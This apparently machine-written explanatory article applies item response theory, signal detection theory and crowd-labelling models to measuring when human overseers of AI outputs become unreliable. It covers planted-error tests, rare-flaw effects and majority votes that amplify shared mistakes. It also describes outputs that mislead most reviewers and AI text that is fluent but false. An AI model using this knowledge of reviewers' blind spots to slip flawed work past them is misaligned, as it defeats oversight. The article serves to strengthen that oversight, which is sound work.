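# Measuring where human oversight becomes unreliable using item difficulty models

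## Human oversight as a measurement problem

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for action to reduce a risk. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues measure its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. That depends largely on whether the person looking at an output can tell that something is wrong with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that appointing someone to look does not ensure that they can.

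An *overseer* is a person who decides whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable. An *item* is a single output or action to judge, such as an answer, a summary or a code change. Psychometrics, the statistics of testing, has models that estimate how likely a person is to get an item right. Researchers built these models for exams, but an overseer's verdict can be right or wrong much as an exam answer can, so the same models could in principle show where oversight becomes unreliable.

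### Where people judge AI systems

During training, developers ask people to compare or score a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. A mistake that they make repeatedly therefore becomes part of what the model learns. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. The code may contain many subtle bugs, and people already miss plenty of bugs in ordinary software.

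Human judgement is also the usual standard in evaluation, even when another AI system does most of the scoring. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how models behave under pressure, checked an AI judge against 50 people recruited online, who scored 50 scenarios. The average human scores and the AI scores correlated at 0.84, but they matched on only 70% of scenarios when sorted into pass, borderline and fail. The study deliberately included 30 borderline scenarios, and the same people and judge would probably have agreed more often on a sample with more clear passes and failures.

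A third use is the approval of actions. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, often ask the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the low rejection rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. About 17% caught it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This drop is large, although Anthropic was arguing for replacing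 these prompts with an automated check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

Suppose that one command in a hundred is dangerous, and that an overseer approves every safe command and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The overseer would be right 99.1% of the time. That average is correct but almost useless, because it mostly counts commands that nobody needed to check. It would also change with the mix of commands, even if the overseer's skill stayed the same. The mix depends on how an organisation routes its work. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not test the reviewers themselves.

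### The UK AI Security Institute's statement of the problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the training version of this problem under the heading "Systematic human error" in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. AISI wrote the agenda for the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on AI alignment and control.

In AISI's set-up, an AI model produces text, code or actions. Human raters say which outputs they prefer, and perhaps how confident they are, and developers use these preferences to align the model. The model has more expertise in the task than the raters or any AI systems that help them. AISI lists several reasons the raters might introduce systematic error into the training signal, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. The problem is how to use raters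 with these limits to train a model whose outputs are actually good.

AISI also assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover, even if nobody can see it at the time. Without this assumption, raters could disagree but none could be mistaken. Measuring how often a rater is right also requires another way to find the correct verdict. AISI gives the example of code that judges cannot assess just by reading it; running the code would often show whether it works. A verdict obtained independently of the overseers under test is a *reference answer*.

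Many of the questions AISI then lists are about remedies. AISI asks whether it would help to give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' verdicts, let raters discuss an output before judging it, or give them more time, which would make each judgement cost more. The answers depend on what kind of mistake the raters are making.

### Accuracy, agreement and systematic error

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which an overseer's verdict matches the reference answer, and *agreement* is the share on which two overseers' verdicts match each other. Olivier Sibony, who studies decision-making, told McKinsey Quarterly that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. But two doctors who give the same diagnosis may both be wrong, and a second opinion from someone who trained at the same hospital may be less informative than it seems.

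Reports on AI often refer to agreement with human labels as accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* counts an answer as correct if it matches labels that people had assigned, and its limitations section acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong. Human labellers can also disagree with each other. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people independently labelled 168 images to check an AI judge. Any two of them gave the same label 58% of the time on average, and some were much stricter than others, a pattern that rating researchers model separately. The AI judge matched the majority verdict on 68% of the images. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. That is a fair reading of the agreement figures, but they don't show whether the majority was right.

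*Systematic error* pushes judgements in the same direction every time, while random error scatters them. *Noise* illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy has a systematic error, and one that gives a new reading each time you step on it has a random one. Averaging ten readings helps with the second scale but not the first. Pooling raters likewise reduces the errors they make independently but not the ones they share.

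The difficulty of doing a task is also distinct from the difficulty of judging it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Leike also argues that evaluation is easier than generation. If a second AI system points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. But judging a task is not always easier than doing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

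*Judging difficulty* therefore has to be measured separately, and it depends on the particular output as well as the task. Some evidence for this comes from AI systems that check other AI systems' answers. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), harder problems made these verifiers worse at recognising correct answers but had no consistent effect on their ability to spot wrong ones. This was partly because the verifiers compared answers with solutions they had worked out themselves. In 39.1% of the cases where a verifier wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake. People may not fail in the same way, but a person who checks an answer by solving the problem again could make the same error.

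### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that use a person's *ability* and an item's properties to give the probability of a correct response. It grew out of the problem that 80% on an easy test means something different from 80% on a hard one. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial on applying these models to language technology, gives an example in which an accuracy of 96.5% on a set of easier items corresponded to the 45th percentile of ability, while 78.9% on a set of harder items corresponded to the 96th.

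The simplest member of the family, the Rasch model, puts ability and difficulty on one scale and uses only the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the probability of a correct judgement and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct judgement, and each extra logit of ability multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The zero point is a convention, so an ability of 1 can be interpreted only relative to the items and people on the same scale.

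An overseer of ability 1 has a 73% chance of giving a correct verdict on an item of difficulty 0, where the gap between ability and difficulty is 1. The chance falls to 50% on an item of difficulty 1 and to 12% on an item of difficulty 3, where the gap is −2. The overseer's average accuracy over the three items is 45%, which doesn't show how much accuracy falls as the items get harder.

If three overseers of ability 1 judge independently and the majority decides, accuracy on the easiest item rises from 73% for a single overseer to 82%, but accuracy on the hardest falls from 12% to 4%. A majority vote amplifies the overseers' individual tendencies, so it lowers accuracy on items that each overseer is more likely to get wrong than right.

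The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at separating strong overseers from weak ones. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops that assumption and gives each item a *discrimination*, written *a*, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct judgement rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

When an item's discrimination, *a*, is high, a small difference in skill decides the outcome. With *a* near zero, skilled overseers do hardly better than unskilled ones, which may mean the item is faulty. Lalor and colleagues suggest using low discrimination to find faulty test questions, such as those with a wrong answer in the key.

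The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing floor, *c*, for the person who has no idea and picks an answer anyway:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

The table gives the chance of a correct verdict for the same overseer of ability 1 under each model.

| Difficulty of the item | Rasch | 2PL, *a* = 2 | 3PL, *a* = 1, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 87% |
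| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 56% |

When a verdict is either "acceptable" or "not acceptable", guessing is right half the time, so one half is a natural floor for a 3PL model. But fixing *c* at one half is risky with oversight data, because it assumes that overseers are never systematically misled, which is in doubt. The model then cannot represent an item that most overseers get wrong. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had got used to approving commands and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, far fewer than they would have caught by guessing. A convincing wrong answer could also make a careful reader do worse than chance.

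All of these formulas also give each overseer a single ability, although a nurse may judge medical answers well and tax advice badly. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, adds a term to the Rasch model for each pairing of person and item, to cover someone who is unusually good or bad at one item. Estimating that term takes repeated trials, because one verdict per person per item is not enough to distinguish special knowledge from luck.

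### From examinations to a reliability map

The Rasch model comes from Georg Rasch's 1960 work, and the 2PL and 3PL models from Allan Birnbaum's 1968 work. These models could be used to make a *reliability map* of oversight, a table or curve showing the estimated probability that specified overseers, under specified conditions, judge each kind of item correctly. Each entry would need a margin of uncertainty and a note of where the reference answers came from. Anthropic's figures of about 17% early in a session and 5% late in it are in effect two entries in such a map, for paid testers and one kind of dangerous command. The conditions matter because overseers' ability may change. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that overseers need. If so, an old map would overestimate the reliability of current overseers.

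When IRT is applied to human oversight, the overseer is the test taker and the AI system's output is the item. Most recent IRT work on AI, including the Stanford AIMS Lab's, instead treats AI models as the test takers and benchmark questions as the items. *RankLLM* (2026), a method for ranking language models, likewise infers how hard a question is from which models fail it. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the oversight case. It estimates the ability of human annotators and the difficulty of items on six datasets, even without a key of correct answers. But those annotators were paid to label data, not to check an AI system's work.

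The evidence that difficulty for models can stand in for difficulty for people is mixed, and none of it concerns oversight directly. When 20 people compared pairs of questions for *RankLLM*, the method's difficulty estimates matched their consensus 90% of the time. However, they were judging which question seemed harder, not showing which one they would get wrong. Lalor and colleagues report comparisons with difficulty estimated from people's actual answers, where the rank correlations were only 0.33 to 0.50, depending on the task and the type of neural network. One item ranked 168th in difficulty for people but first for one network and fifth for another. The networks date from 2019 and were weak by present standards, so the match may have improved since. According to the tutorial, researchers turned to models because collecting answers from people is expensive.

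## What the models can infer with and without correct answers

If an organisation knows the correct verdicts on a set of test items, it can score its overseers' verdicts and use the scores to estimate each overseer's ability and how hard each item is to judge. It can then work out how hard an item can be before an overseer's accuracy falls below a required level. When nobody knows the correct verdicts, which is usually the case, several models can still estimate ability and difficulty from the overseers' verdicts alone, but they depend on overseers being right more often than wrong.

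### The hardest item an overseer can judge reliably

Let *p* be the required accuracy. In the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict equals ability minus difficulty, so the overseer meets the requirement as long as

ability − difficulty ≥ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The hardest item that the overseer can judge to that standard therefore has

difficulty limit = ability − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

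A requirement of 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.20. An overseer of ability 1 therefore meets the requirement only up to a difficulty of 1 − 2.20 = −1.20. That limit is more than two logits below difficulty 1, where the same person is right half the time. A 99% requirement lowers the limit to −3.60. Training that raised the overseer's ability by one logit would recover less than half of that 2.40-logit drop.

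Discrimination (*a*) and a guessing floor (*c*) change the formula to

difficulty limit = ability − (1/*a*) ln((*p* − *c*) / (1 − *p*))

With *a* = 1 and a floor of 0.5, the fraction is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the limit rises to 1 − ln 4 = −0.39. On paper, the floor lets the overseer take on noticeably harder items. But if the floor is wrong and the Rasch model is right, accuracy at a difficulty of −0.39 is 80%, not 90%. (In practice, anyone who changed the model would also re-estimate the difficulties, which would shrink the gap.)

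The floor causes a larger error when an item misleads people. When accuracy is below the floor, the fraction is negative and has no logarithm, so no difficulty fits. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers caught the dangerous command. If their ability is set to 0, the Rasch model gives the command a difficulty of 1.85. With a floor of 0.5, the estimated difficulty grows without limit while the predicted accuracy stays at 50%. The organisation would conclude that its overseers were guessing and that a majority vote would do no harm, but a vote among independent overseers would lower accuracy further.

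### Telling flawed from sound, and leaning towards approval

A single accuracy limit also doesn't distinguish between approving a flawed output and rejecting a sound one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, treats these mistakes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

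Let *H* be the share of flawed outputs that an overseer rejects and *F* the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The theory then describes the overseer with two numbers:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

leaning = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The first, *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the overseer tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The second, which psychologists call the criterion, measures the overseer's leaning. It is positive for someone who tends to approve and negative for someone who tends to reject.

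The table compares two invented overseers who are equally good at telling the outputs apart.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected | 84% | 50% |
| Sound outputs rejected | 16% | 2.3% |
| *d*′ | 2 | 2 |
| Leaning towards approval | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy when half the outputs are flawed | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy when 1% of the outputs are flawed | 84% | 97% |

When flaws are rare, B is much more accurate than A but misses half of the flaws. B already recognises flaws as well as A does, so it needs a reason to reject more often rather than retraining to recognise them.

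An overseer's leaning can also change with how often targets appear. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which changing only the frequency of targets raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Most of the change comes from a stronger leaning towards "nothing there" rather than a loss of *d*′. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues review, the shift appeared only when people learned whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback taught them how rare targets were.

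These experiments used images, not AI outputs. If overseers of AI behave the same way, a test set in which half the outputs are flawed will overstate the share of flaws they catch in ordinary work. A reliability map should therefore state how common flaws were in the test set used for each entry, and give separate figures for flawed and sound outputs.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

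Everything so far assumes that someone can score the verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody has the true answers. They dealt with medical records, where several observers may record different answers about the same patient.

Their model gives every rater an error table. For approve-or-reject verdicts, the table has two free numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed outputs the rater rejects, and *specificity* is the share of sound outputs the rater approves. (Signal detection researchers also use "sensitivity" for *d*′, a different quantity.) The model has one more unknown, the overall share of flawed outputs.

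Estimation starts from a rough guess at the truth, usually the majority verdict on each item. The procedure treats that guess as correct and fills in each rater's error table by counting. It then uses the tables to work out the probability that each item is flawed, now giving reliable raters more weight than careless ones. The new probabilities give better error tables, which give better probabilities, so the procedure repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as slow but sure.

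The resulting estimates can support one rater's verdict over the majority's. Suppose that 20% of outputs are flawed. Rater A rejects 90% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones, while B and C each reject 30% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. A rejects an output that B and C approve, so a majority vote would approve it. The odds that it is flawed start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A's rejection multiplies them by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and each approval multiplies them by 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. The final odds are about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% probability that the output is flawed.

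That multiplication is valid only if the raters make their mistakes independently, given whether the output is flawed. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) call this the model's key assumption in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey of such methods. A small panel's verdicts aren't enough to check it. Three raters, for example, can produce eight patterns of approvals and rejections, which give seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns, two for each rater and one for the share of flawed outputs, so fitting it leaves no information for testing the assumption.

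The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that a rater's error table is the same for every item of a given kind. A rater with 70% sensitivity therefore has a 70% chance of catching a flaw, whether it is obvious or subtle. As a result, the model can identify unreliable raters but not the items that make them unreliable.

### Adding difficulty

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, put item difficulty into a model of this kind. They called it GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". It gives the probability of a correct label as

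P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β is the item's easiness, which is always positive. Difficulty is 1/β. A rater with α = 0 guesses, and a rater with negative α is wrong more often than right, either out of malice or because they misunderstood the instructions.

GLAD multiplies a rater's ability (α) by an item's easiness (β), whereas the Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability. As an item gets harder in GLAD, β approaches zero and every rater's chance of being right approaches 50%. In the Rasch model, a rater of ability 1 has a 12% chance of being right on an item of difficulty 3, but in GLAD a rater with α = 1 always has at least an even chance. GLAD therefore can't represent a competent rater who does worse than chance on hard items, and neither can a model with a guessing floor of 0.5. GLAD also makes a rater with negative ability more accurate as items get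 harder.

GLAD did work well on the labelling problems its inventors had in mind. They asked 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and compared the results with the labels of two certified experts. GLAD agreed with the experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 72%. In a simulation with hard and easy images, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers in this simulation as 25 to 1, but majority vote would almost never be wrong with that ratio. The error rates make sense if the ratio was reversed, in which case the simulation shows that GLAD can pick out a few experts in a mediocre crowd.

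Wullschleger and colleagues wanted to keep the usual meanings of ability and difficulty, so they fitted the standard Rasch, 2PL and 3PL models without reference answers. Their procedure also starts from the majority vote, then alternates between two steps. The trait step estimates ability, difficulty and the other model parameters while holding the current estimate of the correct answers fixed. The label step then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item. They ran 10,000 rounds on each of six datasets for which they had correct answers.

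| Dataset | Task | Raters | Labels per item | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | Telling apart animals that look alike | 20 | 5.0 | 80.8% |
| MusicGenres | Naming the genre of a sound clip | 44 | 4.2 | 69.7% |
| RTE | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 164 | 10 | 89.3% |
| SentimentPolarity | Sorting film reviews into positive and negative | 203 | 5.6 | 88.5% |
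| CIFAR10H | Sorting small pictures into ten classes | 2,571 | 51.4 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR10N | Sorting small pictures into ten classes | 747 | 3.0 | 91.2% |

To test the estimates, they fitted each model a second time with the correct answers supplied and correlated the two sets of results. Without the answers, the models recovered ability well on every dataset except CIFAR10N, where each picture had only three labels. They recovered difficulty less precisely, and the 2PL and 3PL models recovered it poorly on CIFAR10H. People sorted nearly all the CIFAR10H pictures correctly, so there was little difference in difficulty to find. This is a more likely explanation than lack of data, which is hardly plausible with about 51 labels per picture. Discrimination was harder to recover than difficulty, and the guessing floor was the hardest.

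These results are encouraging for ranking raters but are weaker evidence for a reliability map. A correlation measures whether the estimates are in the right order, so it would not change if every difficulty estimate were one logit too low, but a 90% accuracy limit depends on the actual level of difficulty. The majority was also right on more than two thirds of the items in every dataset, so the test provides little evidence about collections of items on which most people are wrong.

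The same applies to a test in which Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half the Dopanim raters with random ones. The IRT models remained robust and beat Dawid–Skene when many raters were affected. But random errors are spread across the 15 kinds of animal, whereas people fooled by the same convincing flaw all give the same wrong verdict.

### Two solutions that fit equally well

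Without reference answers, the Rasch and 2PL models can fit the recorded verdicts equally well whether the raters are competent or reliably wrong. Given any set of estimates, reversing the true verdict on every item and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty produces a second solution with the same fit. A rater who had a 73% chance of being right on an item now has a 27% chance, but the right answer has also been reversed, so the probability of each recorded verdict is unchanged.

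Wullschleger and colleagues choose between them by starting from the majority vote. They argue that the estimates would probably flip only if more than half the labels were wrong, in which case the data would be useless. That argument is reasonable for photographs of animals.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, instead build the choice into the model. They give each rater separate abilities for positive and negative items, as in Dawid–Skene, and each item a difficulty, a discrimination and a guessing floor. They make the choice by requiring every rater's sensitivity to exceed one minus their specificity. In oversight terms, a rater must be more likely to reject a flawed output than a sound one. A rater with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity is on the boundary, because they reject 40% of outputs whether the outputs are flawed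 or sound.

This constraint is weaker than a floor of 0.5, and it suits oversight better. An overseer who rejects 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones easily satisfies it. This overseer misses most dangerous commands, but each rejection is still evidence that the command is dangerous.

Han and colleagues tried versions of the model on two datasets. In one, five dentists looked for decay in about 4,000 dental X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence implied another, for about 3,000 pairs. On both datasets, the version with difficulty, discrimination, and separate sensitivity and specificity predicted held-out ratings best. Adding a guessing floor did not help. The Dawid–Skene model predicted too many items on which raters would split evenly, as expected from a model that ignores difficulty.

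However, none of the models fitted the online workers' ratings well. Even a model that predicted ratings well might not identify the true verdicts, because by the symmetry above, a model with every true verdict reversed could predict the raters' behaviour just as well.

### Rare flaws

GLAD has another problem when flaws are rare. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that because GLAD gives each rater a single ability, it forces the rater's sensitivity and specificity on any item to be equal. An overseer who approves nearly everything judges sound outputs accurately but misses most flaws. GLAD has to average the two, so if 99% of outputs are sound, the overseer's estimated ability will be high.

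Their own model, CC-Rasch, gives each rater one ability for each class of item and each item one difficulty for each class. If *k* is the true class, the chance of a correct label is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability*ₖ* − difficulty*ₖ*)))

On 16 two-class datasets, CC-Rasch correctly labelled 86% of the items in the rarer class on average, compared with 73% for majority vote, 81% for Dawid–Skene and 72% for GLAD. PLAT, an older method built for unbalanced data, did equally well. On a dataset of product labels, CC-Rasch found 83% of the rare items, compared with 61% for majority vote. But its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 0.71, compared with 0.77 for majority vote and 0.84 for Dawid–Skene. Although none of this evidence comes from people overseeing AI, an organisation that used CC-Rasch to look for flawed outputs would probably catch more of them but also investigate more sound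 ones.

Singer and colleagues also derive a condition under which a majority vote finds the rare class. For example, some raters might be more than 90% accurate on flawed outputs while the rest almost always approve them. If the raters err independently, the condition guarantees that a large enough crowd gets the right answer when more than about 56% of its members belong to the accurate group. A few experts in the crowd are not enough, because the other raters would outvote them.

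### Nine approvals of a flawed output

Suppose that ten raters of ability 1 judge an output. Nine approve it and one rejects it, and the output is in fact flawed.

In the Rasch model, two explanations fit these verdicts. If the output is sound, nine of the ten raters were right, so its difficulty is 1 − ln 9 = −1.20. If it is flawed, only one was right, so its difficulty is 1 + ln 9 = 3.20. Both explanations give each approval a probability of 0.9 and the rejection a probability of 0.1, so the verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish an easy sound output from a very deceptive flawed one.

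The result depends instead on the model's assumptions, which all favour the majority. Han and colleagues assume that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in which a difficulty of 3.20 is very unusual. Adding that assumption to the Rasch example and averaging over all possible difficulties gives odds of about 14 to 1 that the output is sound. If one output in ten is flawed, the odds become 124 to 1, and the estimated probability of a flaw is below 1%.

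GLAD also infers that the output is sound, without any such assumption. It cannot represent competent raters who are wrong nine times out of ten, so if the output is flawed, the best fit it allows is that all ten raters were guessing. The verdicts are then about 40 times less likely than if the output were sound.

Hiring more raters does not help. If 90 out of 100 approve, the odds in favour of the wrong answer rise from 14 to 1 towards 81 to 1 in the Rasch example, and become overwhelming under GLAD.

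The mistake then spreads to other estimates. A reliability map shows the output as an easy item that overseers judged with 90% accuracy, when their accuracy was actually 10%. The one rater who saw the flaw is scored as wrong. If this happens repeatedly, that rater's estimated ability falls and their next rejection counts for less. Wullschleger and colleagues similarly warn that ability estimates could be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views.

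Medical statisticians face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) explains that tests often fail together because they measure the same thing, or because all of them are less accurate on mild cases. People who check AI outputs may likewise share the same training, or trust the same fluent explanation. A model can account for shared errors in several ways. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, these give substantially different accuracy estimates, and with ten tests or fewer the data can hardly show which is right. Few AI outputs would get even ten reviewers.

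The models are still worth using. In a simulation, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independent errors biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. An organisation makes the second, worse assumption when it treats a senior reviewer's verdict as correct by definition.

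### Where reference answers can come from

Only information from outside the verdicts can resolve this, but it doesn't have to cover every item. Whitehill and colleagues point out that a model can hold the known answers fixed and estimate everything else.

The most controllable source of correct answers is a planted error, a flaw that someone inserts on purpose and therefore knows about. Airport security has used this method for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one, and tracks their performance. The replaced command in Anthropic's experiment was also a planted error.

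Planted errors help show how strongly nine approvals suggest that an output is sound, though they cannot reveal whether that particular output is flawed. Suppose that raters reject only 10% of planted flaws and 3% of outputs known to be sound. If real flaws resemble the planted ones and the raters err independently, nine approvals and one rejection are about 1.7 times as likely for a flawed output as for a sound one. If one output in ten is flawed, this result raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 16%, whereas the unsupervised calculation put it below 1%. The nine approvals therefore offer little reassurance, and the single rejection is a reason to check the output again.

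The condition that real flaws resemble planted ones is hard to meet. Becker and colleagues had students search for letters that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target and told them afterwards where it was. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind had appeared among the planted ones. Eye tracking suggested the students were looking for the features they had come to expect. Overseers who regularly see planted arithmetic mistakes may become good at catching arithmetic mistakes but no better at noticing a missing safety check.

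Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the letter experiments, it seems to have helped people find targets by making targets appear more common. Suppose 1% of outputs are flawed, and an organisation adds 100 planted errors to 1,000 real outputs to get a usable estimate. About 10% of the outputs its overseers see are now flawed, so they may catch a larger share of errors than they did before the test or will after it. If so, safety improves during the test, but the measured rate overstates how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

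Planted items also take up the overseer's time. The 50 planted displays were a sixth of everything the students looked at in that part of the experiment. That time might be better spent on a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read every scan. However, a second reader gives another verdict rather than a reference answer. The evidence on false alarms is mixed. They stayed rare in the letter experiment, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier study, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also raised false alarms. In live use, someone also has to make sure that a planted flaw the overseer misses never takes effect.

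Expert adjudication avoids the artificial flaws but costs much more per item, and it works only where experts actually know more. Whitehill and colleagues treated two certified experts' judgments of smiles as correct, but noted that the task is difficult even for experts. If an AI system's answers are more accurate than any available expert's, adjudication may only replace one fallible judgment with another.

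Experts need to check a random sample of the items on which raters agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Checking only the disagreements would save money, but experts would never see a flawed output that every rater approved. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that the medical version of this practice, called discrepancy analysis, is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. Most of the checks on agreed items will find no flaw. If 1% of unanimously approved outputs are flawed, experts must check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

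Later events sometimes show whether an output was correct at no extra expense. Code crashes, a customer complains, or an auditor finds a wrong figure in the accounts. These answers don't depend on the original raters' opinions, so they are especially useful for detecting mistakes the raters share. But they come late, sometimes after the harm, and many flaws are never noticed, so the absence of a complaint is poor evidence that an output was sound. They also come mostly from approved outputs. If nobody runs the rejected code, nobody learns whether the rejection was right, and the overseers' specificity remains unknown unless the organisation also tests a sample of rejected outputs.

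## Rating datasets analysed for strictness, scale use and disagreement

People who evaluate AI outputs often give scores, such as 1 to 7 for the accuracy of a summary, instead of approving or rejecting. A score depends on the rater as well as the output. One rater's 6 may be another's 4, and some raters hardly ever use the ends of the scale. Essay examiners have the same problem, and researchers have started to apply the statistical models used in essay marking to ratings of AI outputs. These models can measure how strict a rater is compared with other raters. They are less informative about how hard an output is to judge, and they can treat a difference in values as an error.

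### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, compares each score with the one just below it. If *k* is a score such as "good", and *k* − 1 is the next one down, such as "fair", then

ln(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold(*k*)

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives the higher of the two scores. Better outputs raise those odds. *Criterion difficulty* lowers them for every output, because high scores are harder to get on some criteria than on others. *Severity* lowers them for everything a particular rater scores. The threshold is the added difficulty of moving from "fair" to "good", which may differ from the difficulty of moving from "poor" to "fair".

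Suppose an output has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0 and the threshold for "good" is 0.5. When choosing between "fair" and "good", a rater of severity 0 picks "good" 62% of the time, while a rater of severity 1 picks it 38% of the time.

Criterion difficulty measures how hard it is to earn a high score on a criterion, not how hard the criterion is to judge. Few summaries may deserve full marks for coverage, even if anyone can see which ones do. The model also has no term for a rater's ability. Severity is closer to response bias in signal detection theory, with the sign reversed, since a severe rater leans towards low scores.

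Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called *centrality*, which appears in the model as widely spaced thresholds. Suppose raters use a three-point scale, and an output's quality exactly cancels the criterion difficulty and the rater's severity. A rater with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 gives it the middle score, "fair", 45% of the time, while a rater with thresholds of −2 and 2 does so 79% of the time. If the output is one logit better, the first rater gives it the top score 57% of the time and the second only 26%. The second rater's scores therefore make good and mediocre outputs look more alike than they are.

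Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give each rater separate thresholds and use their standard deviation as a measure of centrality. (They also write that raters who avoid the extremes have thresholds closer together. That contradicts their own measure, and the arithmetic above supports the measure.)

A *halo effect* occurs when a rater's general impression of an output influences their scores on criteria that should be judged separately. A fluent summary might get a high score for accuracy because it reads well, which is a particular worry with AI systems that write false statements fluently. The many-facet model has no term for halo, so it treats a rater's scores on four criteria as four separate pieces of evidence about quality. If the scores all come from one impression, the quality estimate looks more precise than it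 is.

### Why raters must score some of the same outputs

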